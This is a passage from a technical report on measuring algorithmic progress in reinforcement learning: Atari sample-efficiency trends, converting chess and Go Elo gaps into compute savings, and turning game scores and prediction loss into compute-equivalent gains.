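On all three benchmarks, almost every improvement came from off-policy algorithms, which can use the same sample in many updates because they can learn from experience that an older version of the agent collected. Reusing samples does not help every kind of reinforcement learning. Berner and colleagues found that using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning early in Dota 2 training, so they designed the system to use each one about once.

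For the early Atari agents, the compute needed for training probably fell at about the same rate as the number of samples, though the two do not always fall together. Dorner notes that network size stayed the same across the versions of DQN that make up most of the record. Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combined six earlier improvements, made one update for every four actions, as DQN did. So an agent that needed half the frames would have needed roughly half the updates on a network of the same size. Some of the improvements added computation to each update, so 11 months is only an approximate doubling time for training-compute efficiency.

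### Scores when the number of frames is fixed

Dorner also tracked the best median Atari score with the amount of experience fixed. Among agents that trained on 200 million frames per game, this score doubled every 23 months, compared with every 12 months when there was no limit on frames.

Growth rates add, so the part that came from using more frames is the difference between 1/12 and 1/23 of a doubling per month, or one doubling every 25 months. Roughly half of the progress in headline scores therefore came from more experience, and the other half from better algorithms together with more compute per frame. Dorner cautions that both trends rest on few data points, especially the one without a limit.

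Between 2015 and 2020, the most ambitious projects went from training on 200 million frames per Atari game to 90 billion, or from about 39 days of play at normal speed to about 48 years. Faster simulation and more hardware made this practical. DQN took nine and a half days to train on 200 million frames, while MuZero trained on 20 billion in 12 hours.

The 23-month doubling time for the score is compatible with the 11-month halving time for the frames needed to reach DQN's level. A single improvement in an algorithm can change the score and the number of frames needed by different factors.

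### Atari since 2020

Dorner found no improvement in sample efficiency on the 57 games after 2018. Researchers studying learning from little experience had begun to move to a smaller test, Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent gets just under two hours of play per game, about as much as the human tester had for practice. Recent papers usually report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all human-normalized scores, where 1 is human level.

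EfficientZero, a 2021 agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead, learned as efficiently as the human tester. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports similar scores for BBF, an agent that has no such model and took at most a quarter of the running time.

BBF is a modified version of the SR-SPR agent, and it needed a fifth as many samples to reach human level. Of the later results, this pair comes closest to a fair comparison over time, because the agents share most of their design and were tested on the same games with the same target. SR-SPR appeared at a workshop in late 2022 and BBF followed in May 2023. A fivefold gain in about half a year is a doubling time of roughly two and a half months. But like the Go result, this estimate is weak because it relies on only two systems released a short time apart. In this case, several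 researchers also worked on both.

Schwarzer and colleagues also report that BBF needed at least 16 times fewer samples than DQN, Rainbow and IQN, another agent of that generation. Converting this into a rate of progress would be a mistake, because the older agents' developers had tuned them for long runs, and other researchers later made Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient just by changing its settings.

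BBF also uses much more compute per frame than DQN, so comparing their frame counts doesn't show the difference in compute. BBF makes eight updates for every action, 32 times as many as DQN, and its network is far larger. A full run still takes only about six hours on a single graphics processor because BBF processes so little experience.

Progress on this benchmark since 2023 looks slow. Two 2025 papers on learned models of games, *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, name EfficientZero V2, from 2024, as the best agent at the time. Like its predecessor, it searches ahead before each action.

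The results from 2026 are modest by comparison. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, report an interquartile mean of 1.070, against 1.045 for BBF. Their agent beats the human score in 14 games, compared with 12 for BBF, but its plain average is lower, at 1.80 against 2.25. Their comparison leaves out both versions of EfficientZero, so it doesn't establish a new record. The new method in *NASDAQ* (2026) averages 0.93, below the 1.25 of DreamerV3, an agent from 2023.

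Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, had five copies of BBF learn together and average their predictions. To save compute, they ran every agent with two updates per action instead of BBF's usual eight. The interquartile mean rose from 0.84 to 0.96, but training took about eight times as much compute. Making BBF's network about five times larger took 14 times as much compute and lowered the score to 0.72. The ensemble is an improvement if experience is scarce, but it could easily be worse than a single copy if compute is the constraint.

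None of these 2026 results gives the number of samples needed to match BBF, so they yield no doubling time. Small score differences between papers are also hard to trust. DreamerV3's average is 1.25 in *NASDAQ* but 1.12 in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a larger gap than the one between their agent and BBF on the interquartile mean. A slow period on one benchmark also doesn't mean that the whole field has stalled. In 2023, Schwarzer and colleagues had already proposed a more demanding goal for Atari research.

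The 100,000-step results should not be joined to Dorner's 11-month trend because they cover 26 games instead of 57, use a different average, and use human level as the target instead of DQN's score.

### The rates side by side

The table compares these rates with the longer-run estimates for vision and language from Hernandez and Brown, Erdil and Besiroglu, and Ho and colleagues. It omits the two trends in Atari scores, which don't measure efficiency, and the chess engine record, which concerns compute used during play.

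| Record | Resource | Target | Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, retrained networks | Training compute | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 16 | 16 |
| Image recognition, retrained networks | Training compute | ResNet-50's accuracy | 2015–2019 | 2 | 17 |
| Image recognition, published results | Training compute | A range of accuracies | From 2012 | Over 100 | 9 |
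| Language-model pretraining | Training compute | A range of losses | 2012–2023 | 231 | 8.4 |
| Translation | Training compute | Seq2Seq's score | 2014–2017 | 2 | 6 |
| Translation | Training compute | GNMT's score | 2016–2017 | 2 | 4 |
| Go | Training compute | AlphaGo Zero's strength | About 1 year | 2 | 4 |
| Dota 2 | Training compute (network updates only) | OpenAI Five's skill | 2 to 3 months in 2019 | 2 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
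| Atari, 57 games | Frames | Median scores of four agents, DQN to C51 | 2015–2019 | Up to 13 | 10 to 18 |
| Atari, 26 games | Steps | Human level | 2022–2023 | 2 | About 2.5 |
| Simulated control, state-based | Frames | Fixed score on each task | 2015–2020 | About 20 | 5 to 24 |
| Simulated control, pixel-based | Frames | Fixed score on each task | 2018–2020 | 12 | 4 to 9 |

Before any correction, the length of the record predicts the doubling time better than the type of learning does. Every record of three years or less, including both translation results, has a doubling time of 9 months or less. In the longer records, doubling times range from 8 to 17 months for vision and language and from 5 to 24 months for reinforcement learning, with Atari at 10 to 18 and state-based control averaging 11. These numbers alone don't clearly show that reinforcement learning improves faster.

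However, the longer records measure compute in vision and language but frames in reinforcement learning. The Atari trend at DQN's level allows the best comparison between them, since frames and compute probably fell together there, and its halving time of 11 months is well within the range for vision and language. The only direct measurements of training compute in reinforcement learning are the two pairs from Go and Dota 2.

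## Converting chess and Go ratings into compute savings

The comparison of AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero is made at equal playing strength, so the ratio of their training compute is the compute saving. Most records of progress in chess and Go list ratings instead. Converting a rating difference into a compute saving also requires measuring how much extra compute the weaker program would need to close the gap.

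### From a rating gap to a compute factor

Elo ratings predict results. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's average score per game should be

**expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))**

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. Expected scores depend only on rating differences, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

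*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) gives an equivalent form of the Elo formula in which each player has a strength γ. When A plays B, A's expected score is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), and each player's rating is 400 × log₁₀(γ). A 400-point lead therefore means ten times the opponent's strength and ten times the opponent's expected score. The formula doesn't include compute, so one program might need twice the compute to gain 400 points and another a thousand times as much, depending on the game and on how well each program uses extra calculation.

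To find the exchange rate, a researcher can let the older program play itself with twice the compute on one side. The result shows how much Elo one doubling buys, and then

**compute factor = 2^(rating gap / Elo per doubling)**

If doubling compute adds 100 Elo, a 200-point gap equals two doublings, or a factor of 4 in compute. If it adds only 50 Elo, the same gap equals four doublings, or a factor of 16. Halving the Elo gained per doubling squares the estimated compute savings, so errors in that figure matter most when the rating gap is large.

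Converting a rating gain into compute savings requires the older program's exchange rate between compute and rating points, because the compute-equivalent gain is defined as how much more compute the older method would need to match the newer one. Tests of modern engines on old hardware use the newer program's exchange rate and can give a different factor.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers constantly measure the Elo effect of proposed changes. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, convert its ratings with the rule

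**compute factor = exp(rating gap / 142.987)**

A doubling is then worth 142.987 × ln(2), or about 99 Elo.

Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) allows a check on this rule by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The gap between them is 631 Elo in Stockfish's own tests, which match new versions against old ones, but 379 Elo on the CCRL list, which rates many different engines. The rule converts the first gap into a compute saving of about 82 times and the second into about 14 times.

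Hippke also measured the saving directly by varying the two engines' thinking time. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, with a stated range of 30 to 35. That is five doublings in eight years, or one about every 19 months. The rule gives a doubling time of 15 months from the self-play gap and 25 months from the CCRL gap. All of these figures cover the compute used to play and exclude the compute used to train the small neural network with which Stockfish has evaluated positions since 2020.

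The rule's constant seems to come from tests of very small speedups. According to *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, the developers tested speedups of 2% to 16%. In games with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move, each 1% of extra speed added about 1.43 Elo. A 1% increase is about 0.01 on a natural-logarithm scale, so the constant would be 1.43 / 0.01, or 143. The developers recommend this straight-line estimate only for speedups below about 5%, but Erdil and colleagues apply it to gains of several hundredfold.

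The same page has results for larger changes. Giving Stockfish eight times as long in 60-second games raised its rating by 218 Elo, compared with the 297 predicted by the rule. In 10-second games, two matches together imply a gain of about 393 Elo from the same eightfold increase. The table applies each exchange rate to both of Hippke's gaps.

| Source of the exchange rate | Elo per doubling | Saving from 379 Elo | Saving from 631 Elo |
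|---|---|---|---|
| Small speedups, 60-second games (the rule) | 99 | 14× | 82× |
| Small speedups, 10-second games | 146 | 6× | 20× |
| Eight times the time, 60-second games | 73 | 37× | 410× |
| Eight times the time, 10-second games | 131 | 7× | 28× |

Two of the eight results, 28 and 37, are close to the measured factor of 32, and both have a plausible justification. The 28 combines a self-play gap with a self-play exchange rate from games about as short as Hippke's. The 37 combines the CCRL gap, which comes from somewhat longer games, with the exchange rate from 60-second games. But with eight combinations, two close matches could easily be luck.

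The direct match is also limited because Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and the example command runs only 100 rounds. If half of 100 games end in draws, the standard error is about 25 Elo, or roughly a quarter of a doubling in compute, so the range of 30 to 35 for the factor looks too narrow. A wider range would hardly change the doubling time, which would be 22 months for a factor of 20 and 17 months for a factor of 50.

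Hippke also found that giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute, about the improvement in desktop processors over the period, closed only 189 Elo of the gap. This is harder to explain, because at that rate (63 Elo per doubling) the five doublings in a factor of 32 would close 315 Elo, less than either published gap. The factor of 32 is still more trustworthy than the Elo figures, because it only requires finding the point at which the two engines score equally.

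### The exchange rate falls as play improves

No single figure for Elo gained per doubling of compute could convert ratings across the whole history of chess engines. In Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 plays itself with half the thinking time on one side, and the match is repeated at shorter and shorter times, from 17.5 million positions per move down to about 4,000. Doubling the thinking time added 335 Elo at the bottom of this range but only 14 at the top. The individual steps are noisy, and the 14 comes from only 100 games, but the overall decline is far too large to be noise.

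A similar experiment with Houdini 3, a 2013 engine, gave a smoother curve. Doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 Elo, the next doubling added 280, and the last, from 2 million to 4 million, added 79.

When the Elo gained per doubling of compute changes this much, the gap has to be converted one doubling at a time. Near the bottom of Houdini's range, 379 Elo takes about 1.25 doublings, or 2.4 times the compute, while near the top it takes 3.7 doublings, or 13 times the compute.

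Other engines also show diminishing returns to search. In the TalkChess thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, one participant put the average gain for versions of the engine Komodo at 90 Elo when time per move doubled from 3 to 6 seconds and 70 when it doubled from 30 to 60. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The network played at 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 Elo.

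| Engine | Increase in playing compute | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3 | 4,000 to 8,000 positions per move | 280 |
| Houdini 3 | 2 million to 4 million positions per move | 79 |
| Komodo | 3 to 6 seconds per move | 90 |
| Komodo | 30 to 60 seconds per move | 70 |
| Stockfish 7 | 20% more time in 5-second games | 145 |
| Stockfish 15 | 20% more time in 5-second games | 93 |
| Braun's network | 100 to 1,000 searches per move | 141 |
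| Braun's network | 10,000 to 100,000 searches per move | 41 |

The two Stockfish rows, which use results from *Useful data*, are the hardest to reconcile with a fixed rule. Both have the same time limit, but doubling compute raises the newer version's rating by about a third less. A rule fitted to one version will therefore be wrong for versions released several years earlier or later.

Some of the decline may come from how developers test and tune their engines. Hippke points out that they test mostly in fast games, where an engine searches a few million positions per move, and that probably nobody tunes an engine to play well with a few thousand. Braun's last step also slightly understates the value of search, because the network ran more searches in parallel at the largest budget, and parallel searches can't use each other's unfinished results. Draws also contribute to the decline, and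 they affect the rating gap as well as the exchange rate.

### Opponents, draws and ceilings

The difference between 631 and 379 Elo comes from the choice of opponents. Stockfish's developers look for changes that make a new version beat an old one. Some of these changes may exploit weaknesses of the old version that other engines don't share, so they help less against a varied field. Hippke concludes that self-testing inflates ratings. This matters little if the exchange rate also comes from self-play, because both numbers are then too high. Dividing a self-play gap by an exchange rate from a mixed rating list would exaggerate the saving.

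Self-play does not always distort the result. To check their Connect Four ratings, Neumann and Gros also rated their agents only against opponents of varying strength built from a program that can calculate perfect play. Elo rose with network size at almost the same rate as when the agents played each other.

Draws compress Elo differences. In an example from the Stockfish FAQ, an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It is clearly better than its opponent, but its 58.5% score gives it a lead of only 60 Elo. Counting just the decisive games would give 391 Elo. Top engines now draw almost every game that starts from a balanced position, so extra compute may improve their play without raising their ratings much. In another TalkChess discussion, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reported that the Elo gain from each further doubling of processor time shrinks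 much more slowly when the calculation leaves out draws.

Testers get around this by starting games from positions that favour one side, but the rating gap then depends on which positions they choose. *Useful data* reports that in 60-second games, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo with one collection of openings and by 72 with another. The rule would convert these gaps into savings of 3.1 and 1.6 times. Yet Stockfish 14 was still behind on both collections with eight times as much time, and the developers estimated that it would need about 16 times as much to draw level. In 10-second games, they estimated that it would need about 6 times as much.

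The figure of 16 is an extrapolation, but the test at eight times already shows that the rule badly understates the saving. The two versions came out in July 2021 and September 2024, so the doubling time is about 15 months in short games and 9 or 10 in long ones. Both are shorter than the 19 months from Hippke's match, which suggests that the doubling time for chess isn't fixed at 19 months.

Very large gaps in strength cause a different problem. Before testing the two versions of Stockfish, Hippke had tried to compare the engine with Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Such a result sets a minimum for the gap but doesn't show how large it is. Rating lists avoid this by linking distant engines through a chain of intermediate opponents. This method assumes that strength is transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by a predictable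 margin. Jones calls this assumption the central limitation of Elo and gives rock-paper-scissors as a game in which the ratings are worthless.

Ratings also have a ceiling wherever perfect play is possible. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros's agents stopped improving with size once they were within 10 Elo of the perfect player. Near such a ceiling, doubling compute adds almost no Elo, so the formula can turn a gap of a few points into an enormous but nearly meaningless compute factor.

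### Exchange rates for training compute

The conversions so far apply to compute used during play. Training compute needs a separate conversion, and the best measurements for it come from board games small enough that researchers could train hundreds of agents.

For Hex, Jones fitted the best rating at each level of training compute with

**Elo = 510 × log₁₀(training FLOP) − 430 × board size − 4,400**

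up to a maximum of zero, which stands for perfect play. The law does not hold for the smallest training runs, where agents play no better than at random. In the range where it holds, ten times more training compute buys about 500 Elo, and a doubling buys about 150. Each step up in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, raises the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

Neumann and Gros trained similar agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate part of the board after each move. In both games, playing strength γ grew with training compute C as γ ∝ C^0.55. Multiplying the exponent by 400 gives 220 Elo for a tenfold increase in compute, or 66 per doubling. The same calculation gives an exponent of about 1.3 for Jones's Hex results. A 300-Elo improvement would therefore equal a fourfold compute saving in Hex but a 23-fold saving in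 Connect Four.

Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It may come from the games themselves, or from Jones making networks both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros only made them wider. They also left most training settings untuned and warn that tuning could change the exponent. Whatever the cause, applying one game's exchange rate to another could introduce a severalfold error.

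Sources also differ in what they count as training compute. Neumann and Gros count the compute used to play practice games and leave out the updates to the network, which were a tiny share of the total. The published Dota 2 figures for OpenAI Five include the updates but not the games.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reference point for converting Elo into compute. Suppose one system makes n independent attempts at a problem, its rival makes m, and each keeps its best. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first system wins with probability n / (n + m). This is the Elo formula with strength equal to the number of attempts. Making ten times as many attempts adds exactly 400 Elo, and making twice as many adds about 120. Jones had already noticed that Hex agents behave roughly like this. An agent with twice its opponent's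 compute wins about two-thirds of games, although the fitted slope implies about 70%.

The same approach works for a single-player game if agents compete for the higher score. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) ran every agent on the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Increasing training compute tenfold raised ratings by 241 Elo in Starpilot, a simple shooting game, and by 224 in Craftax, a survival game. Both are close to the 220 for Connect Four and Pentago, though with so few games this may be a coincidence.

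Zheng and colleagues also tested how well such a law extrapolates. They fitted it to training runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP, then trained agents with 10¹⁹ FLOP. In both games, the predicted ratings were about 80 Elo too high. At these exchange rates, that is an error of slightly more than a factor of two in compute, which is small enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from none but too large to confirm a saving of 1.5 times.

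In some games, Elo ratings can't be converted into compute at a stable rate. In a follow-up study, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that Elo in Checkers and Oware, a seed-capturing game, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings, so a ceiling of perfect play does not explain the fall. In both games the board empties during play, so many games end in the same few positions. The largest Oware networks became better at these easy endings and worse at the openings, where good play matters more.

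In Jones's work on Hex, ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search during play. Since ten times more training adds 500 Elo, doubling the playing compute adds roughly 130. However, when Neumann and Gros fixed the playing compute per move, larger networks had to search fewer positions, and beyond a certain size, making them larger did not improve play. A rating gain from training may therefore shrink or disappear under a different time limit.

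For full-size Go, these laws mainly give a reason to be cautious about the eightfold compute saving between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Neumann and Gros observe that both systems improved very little late in training, perhaps because their networks were up to 100 times too small for the compute used to train them. When ratings rise this slowly, a small rating error shifts the point where the two systems appear equally strong by many training steps. The laws were fitted to much simpler games, so they can't show how large that error is.

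### How to check a published conversion

A claim that some rating gain equals some compute saving is only as good as the matches behind it. These checks catch most of the problems:

- Look first for a direct match in which the older program gets more compute until the scores are level. It needs no exchange rate and should normally override a converted figure.
- Check that the hardware stayed the same. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes a jump in the Swedish computer-chess ratings in 2008, when the list's organisers introduced faster machines and a much stronger engine at the same time. The average program on the list gained 120 points.
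- See whether the compute is for training or for playing, and whether the figure is in operations, seconds or positions searched. An engine with a neural network may do much more work per position.
- The exchange rate should come from the older program, in the same game and at a similar time limit. It should also cover the whole gap. A slope measured on a 10% speedup is weak evidence about a 30-fold saving.
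- Both the gap and the exchange rate should come from the same kind of opponents and the same opening positions.
- Count the games. The Stockfish FAQ recommends tens of thousands for comparing top engines. An error of 20 Elo changes the compute factor by about 15% if a doubling is worth 100 Elo, but by about 40% if it is worth only 40.
- Treat any conversion near perfect play, or among engines that draw nearly every game, as a rough lower or upper bound at best.

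## Converting Atari scores and prediction loss into compute savings

Atari scores and prediction losses don't measure computation, so, like Elo ratings, they have to be converted into compute savings. A formula can convert losses because they usually fall along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Game scores are harder to convert because they often follow no simple curve, and the Atari records list frames instead of operations.

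### Human-normalized scores

Atari games use very different scales. A human tester averages 14.6 points in Pong and 35,829 in Crazy Climber, according to the reference scores that van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, list for 26 games. To combine games, researchers convert each score with a formula that *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out:

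**human-normalized score = (agent's score − random score) / |human score − random score|**

In Pong, random play scores −20.7. An agent that scores 5.2 is 25.9 points above random play, and the human is 35.3 points above it, so the agent's normalized score is 25.9/35.3, or 73%.

An agent's score as a percentage of human level depends on which reference scores go into the formula. For the game Assault, van Hasselt and colleagues use a human score of 742 points, while Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, uses 1,496. An agent that scores 352 points is at 25% of human level with van Hasselt's reference scores and 8% with Kielak's.

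The next choice is how to average scores across games. Kielak gives normalized scores for two agents after 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. OTRainbow is a retuned version of Rainbow, and SimPLe learns a simulation of each game and practises inside it. Three ways of averaging those scores lead to three different conclusions about how the agents compare.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
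|---|---|---|---|
| OTRainbow | 29% | 20% | 17% |
| SimPLe | 37% | 10% | 17% |

SimPLe has the higher mean because it scores almost twice the human level in Boxing and Crazy Climber. Feigenbaum and colleagues name Boxing, Breakout and Krull as games that are relatively easy for agents and inflate the mean. The median, by contrast, is too insensitive to individual scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing its median. They recommend the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. The table's interquartile means are based on the 26 game averages, though researchers normally use all the individual training runs.

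Chance also affects the ranking. Agarwal and colleagues trained five agents 100 times each on all 26 games, then checked how much the median varied when they used only some of the runs. They found that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs, whereas most papers on this benchmark had used three or five. The published medians put OTRainbow ahead of van Hasselt's retuned Rainbow, but the 100 runs suggest that van Hasselt's agent may be better.

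### Why doubling a score is not doubling ability

Kielak also trained Rainbow with its standard settings and recorded its scores after one and two million actions. Doubling the agent's experience affected its score differently from game to game.

| Game | After 1 million actions | After 2 million actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 545% | 539% | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 93% | 108% | 1.2 |
| Breakout | 48% | 102% | 2.1 |
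| Kangaroo | 18% | 141% | 8.0 |

Doubling the agent's experience multiplied its Kangaroo score by eight and did not raise its Krull score, but changes in score don't measure changes in ability. The rules of each game explain much of the difference. In StarPilot, the agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, observe that reaching an average of 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill.

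Fixing a score and comparing what each agent needs to reach it, as Dorner did, avoids this problem only if researchers measure the score the same way for both agents. Some papers report an agent's best evaluation during training instead of its performance at the end. Published figures had put CURL ahead of a rival, van Hasselt's agent, but when Agarwal and colleagues evaluated van Hasselt's agent by CURL's more generous method, it scored far above CURL.

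Errors in the score also cause errors in the resource count. Van Hasselt's agent matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 actions and was about 25% above it after 100,000, so overstating the target by 25% around that level would raise the estimated experience by a factor of 1.4. The error would be larger where the learning curve is flatter.

### Trading computation for samples

Fixing the score yields a saving in samples, which still has to become a saving in compute:

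**change in compute = change in samples × change in compute per sample**

The retuned versions of Rainbow show how much computation per sample matters. Dorner credits van Hasselt and colleagues and Kielak together with cutting the number of samples Rainbow needs more than tenfold, and gives Kielak's figure of 32 times more computation per sample. Both numbers describe Kielak's agent, at least roughly, so its total compute rose by 32 / 10, or about threefold. They don't describe van Hasselt's agent.

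Standard Rainbow makes one update for every four actions, using a random batch of 32 stored steps. OTRainbow uses the same kind of network but makes eight updates per action, which is 32 times as many. Its median score after 100,000 actions is 20%. In Kielak's results, standard Rainbow's median score is about 14% after one million actions and about 70% after two million, so it reaches 20% between those two points. OTRainbow therefore needs 10 to 20 times fewer actions to reach 20%, but makes 1.6 to 3.2 times as many updates in total. Since 20% is much closer to 14% than to 70%, standard Rainbow probably reaches it soon after one million actions, and the increase in compute is probably close to threefold.

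Van Hasselt and colleagues' version of Rainbow updates its network once per action, only four times as often as the original. Each update uses rewards from the next 20 steps instead of 3, and the network is smaller. A rough count from the listed layer sizes suggests that one pass through it takes five to seven times fewer operations, so compute per sample probably fell slightly even with four times as many updates. The agent also learned from fewer samples, so its total compute must have fallen too, at least for the low scores that agents reach on this benchmark.

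So one retuning of Rainbow saved samples by using more compute, while another saved both samples and compute. The two look alike if we count only samples. For example, a tenfold saving in samples over two years would mean that sample efficiency doubled about every 7 months, but with OTRainbow's settings, compute efficiency would have fallen over the same period.

Whether OTRainbow's exchange is worthwhile depends on how long a sample takes to collect. Suppose one step in the environment takes time e and standard Rainbow's computation takes time u per step. Ten steps of standard Rainbow take 10e + 10u, and the single step that replaces them takes e + 32u. These are equal when e is about 2.4 times u, so OTRainbow takes less time overall for a slow robot and more for a fast simulated game. Hilton and colleagues use the same idea in a general formula, in which total compute is proportional to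 the number of samples multiplied by the compute needed to run the network and the environment for one step.

Extra computation does not replace samples at a fixed rate. When Van Hasselt and colleagues used four times as many stored steps in each update, instead of updating four times as often, the agent processed the same number of stored steps but performed much worse. SimPLe uses far more computation than OTRainbow, because it makes almost four times as many updates to its game-playing network and also trains a simulation. Kielak reports more than three weeks of training for SimPLe and less than a day for OTRainbow, yet each agent beat the other on 13 of the 26 games.

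Enlarging the network can also save samples, but only up to a point. Hilton and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on the hard version of StarPilot. Extrapolating from the trend, they estimated that even an infinitely wide network would need about half as many samples as their largest network did to reach that network's final score.

Kielak concludes that most of the recent gains in sample efficiency came from more updates per sample, not from the new methods that researchers had credited. The experiments support this for SimPLe and for one other method, EBU, which Kielak compared with a more frequently updated DQN. They don't show that it holds for later agents, but it can't be ruled out from any record that counts only samples.

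### From prediction loss to compute

Supervised training and language-model pretraining have a smoother measure of performance. As Hilton and colleagues note, the loss of a generative model follows a power law in training compute plus a constant:

**L = E + A·C^(−a)**

The removable loss, L − E, equals A·C^(−a), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to training runs. E is the error that no model can remove, for example because nobody could always guess the next word of a text. Multiplying compute by k therefore multiplies the removable loss by k^(−a).

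If a new method reaches a lower loss with the same compute, its compute-equivalent gain is the k that would bring the old method's removable loss down to the same level. Solving for k gives

**compute-equivalent gain = (old removable loss / new removable loss)^(1/a)**

A 10% cut in removable loss makes the ratio 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. If a is 0.05, the exponent 1/a is 20, and the gain is 1.11 to the power of 20, or about 8. If a is 0.15, the exponent is 6.7 and the gain is only about 2. If this cut had taken a year, the doubling time would be 4 months with the lower a and 12 months with the higher. The gap between these doubling times comes entirely from the slope of the older method's curve, and it is about as large as the gap between the published rates for Go and Atari.

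The compute gain also depends on the estimate of E. In an invented example, the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.95. If E is 1.5, the removable loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the 10% cut just described. If E is 1.7, the removable loss falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and with a at 0.15 the gain rises from 2.0 to 3.4. In practice, errors in E and a partly cancel, because researchers fit both to the same data and a higher E usually comes with a higher a.

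Published exponents span a much wider range than 0.05 to 0.15. In the language-model law that Ho and colleagues used, parameters and data have separate exponents. If those exponents are equal and developers split compute optimally between the two, a is half of either one. Halving the two data exponents that Whitfill compared, 0.37 and 0.04, gives 0.185 and 0.02, so the same 10% cut in loss would correspond to a compute saving of 1.8 times or nearly 200 times. Converting a reported drop in loss into a compute saving therefore requires an exponent measured on the older method.

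### Intrinsic performance

Hilton and colleagues offer a way to do the same for reinforcement learning when scores follow no neat curve. They replace the score with the least compute needed to reach it, which they call intrinsic performance. Measuring it takes several steps:

1. Train networks of many sizes with the same algorithm and the same procedure.
2. Plot each network's score against the compute used so far.
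3. For each score, find the network that reached it with the least compute.
4. Use that amount of compute as the measure of performance for any agent with that score.

For example, if the least compute any network in the family needs to score 15 in StarPilot is 10¹⁵ FLOP, then every agent that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOP. Measuring performance in compute this way removes the effect of the game's uneven scoring.

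Hilton and colleagues tested this on three games from the Procgen collection, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and an artificial task in which the agent earns a reward for naming a handwritten digit. In all of them, intrinsic performance I was close to a power law in the network's size N and the number of samples S:

**I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (S_c/S)^(α_S)**

N_c, S_c and the exponents are constants for each task. The equation has the same form as an early scaling law for language models, with I^(−β) in place of the loss. Either a small network or a small number of samples limits performance, however large the other is.

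The exponents show how to divide a growing compute budget. The best network size grows as compute to the power of 1 / (1 + α_N/α_S).

| Task | Exponent for the best network size | Growth in size for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen games | 0.40 to 0.65 | 2.5 to 4.5 times |
| Handwritten digits | 0.66 to 0.80 | 4.6 to 6.3 times |
| Dota 2, one against one | About 0.76 | 5.8 times |
| Language modelling, careful measurement | About 0.50 | 3.2 times |

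Hilton and colleagues think the exponent might be near 0.5 everywhere if researchers measured it carefully enough, but they consider their results inconclusive. They used one long training run for each network instead of a separate run for every compute budget, which can distort exponents. Reinforcement learning was also less regular early in training, so they discarded at least the first 1/64 of each Procgen run.

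None of these exponents can replace a in the loss formula, because they describe the best network size, whereas a describes how quickly performance improves with compute. Intrinsic performance is defined as an amount of compute, so it rises in proportion to compute for the most efficient network at each compute budget.

One of the games, CoinRun, does have a measure that behaves like a loss. The agent either collects the coin at the end of a level or fails, and the ratio of failures to successes fell as intrinsic performance to the power of −0.40 in the easy version and −0.48 in the hard one. Halving this ratio takes 5.7 times as much compute in the easy version and 4.2 times as much in the hard one. But going from one failure per ten successes to one per twenty raises the average score only from 9.1 to 9.5 out of 10, so a more than fourfold compute saving can look like a 5% gain.

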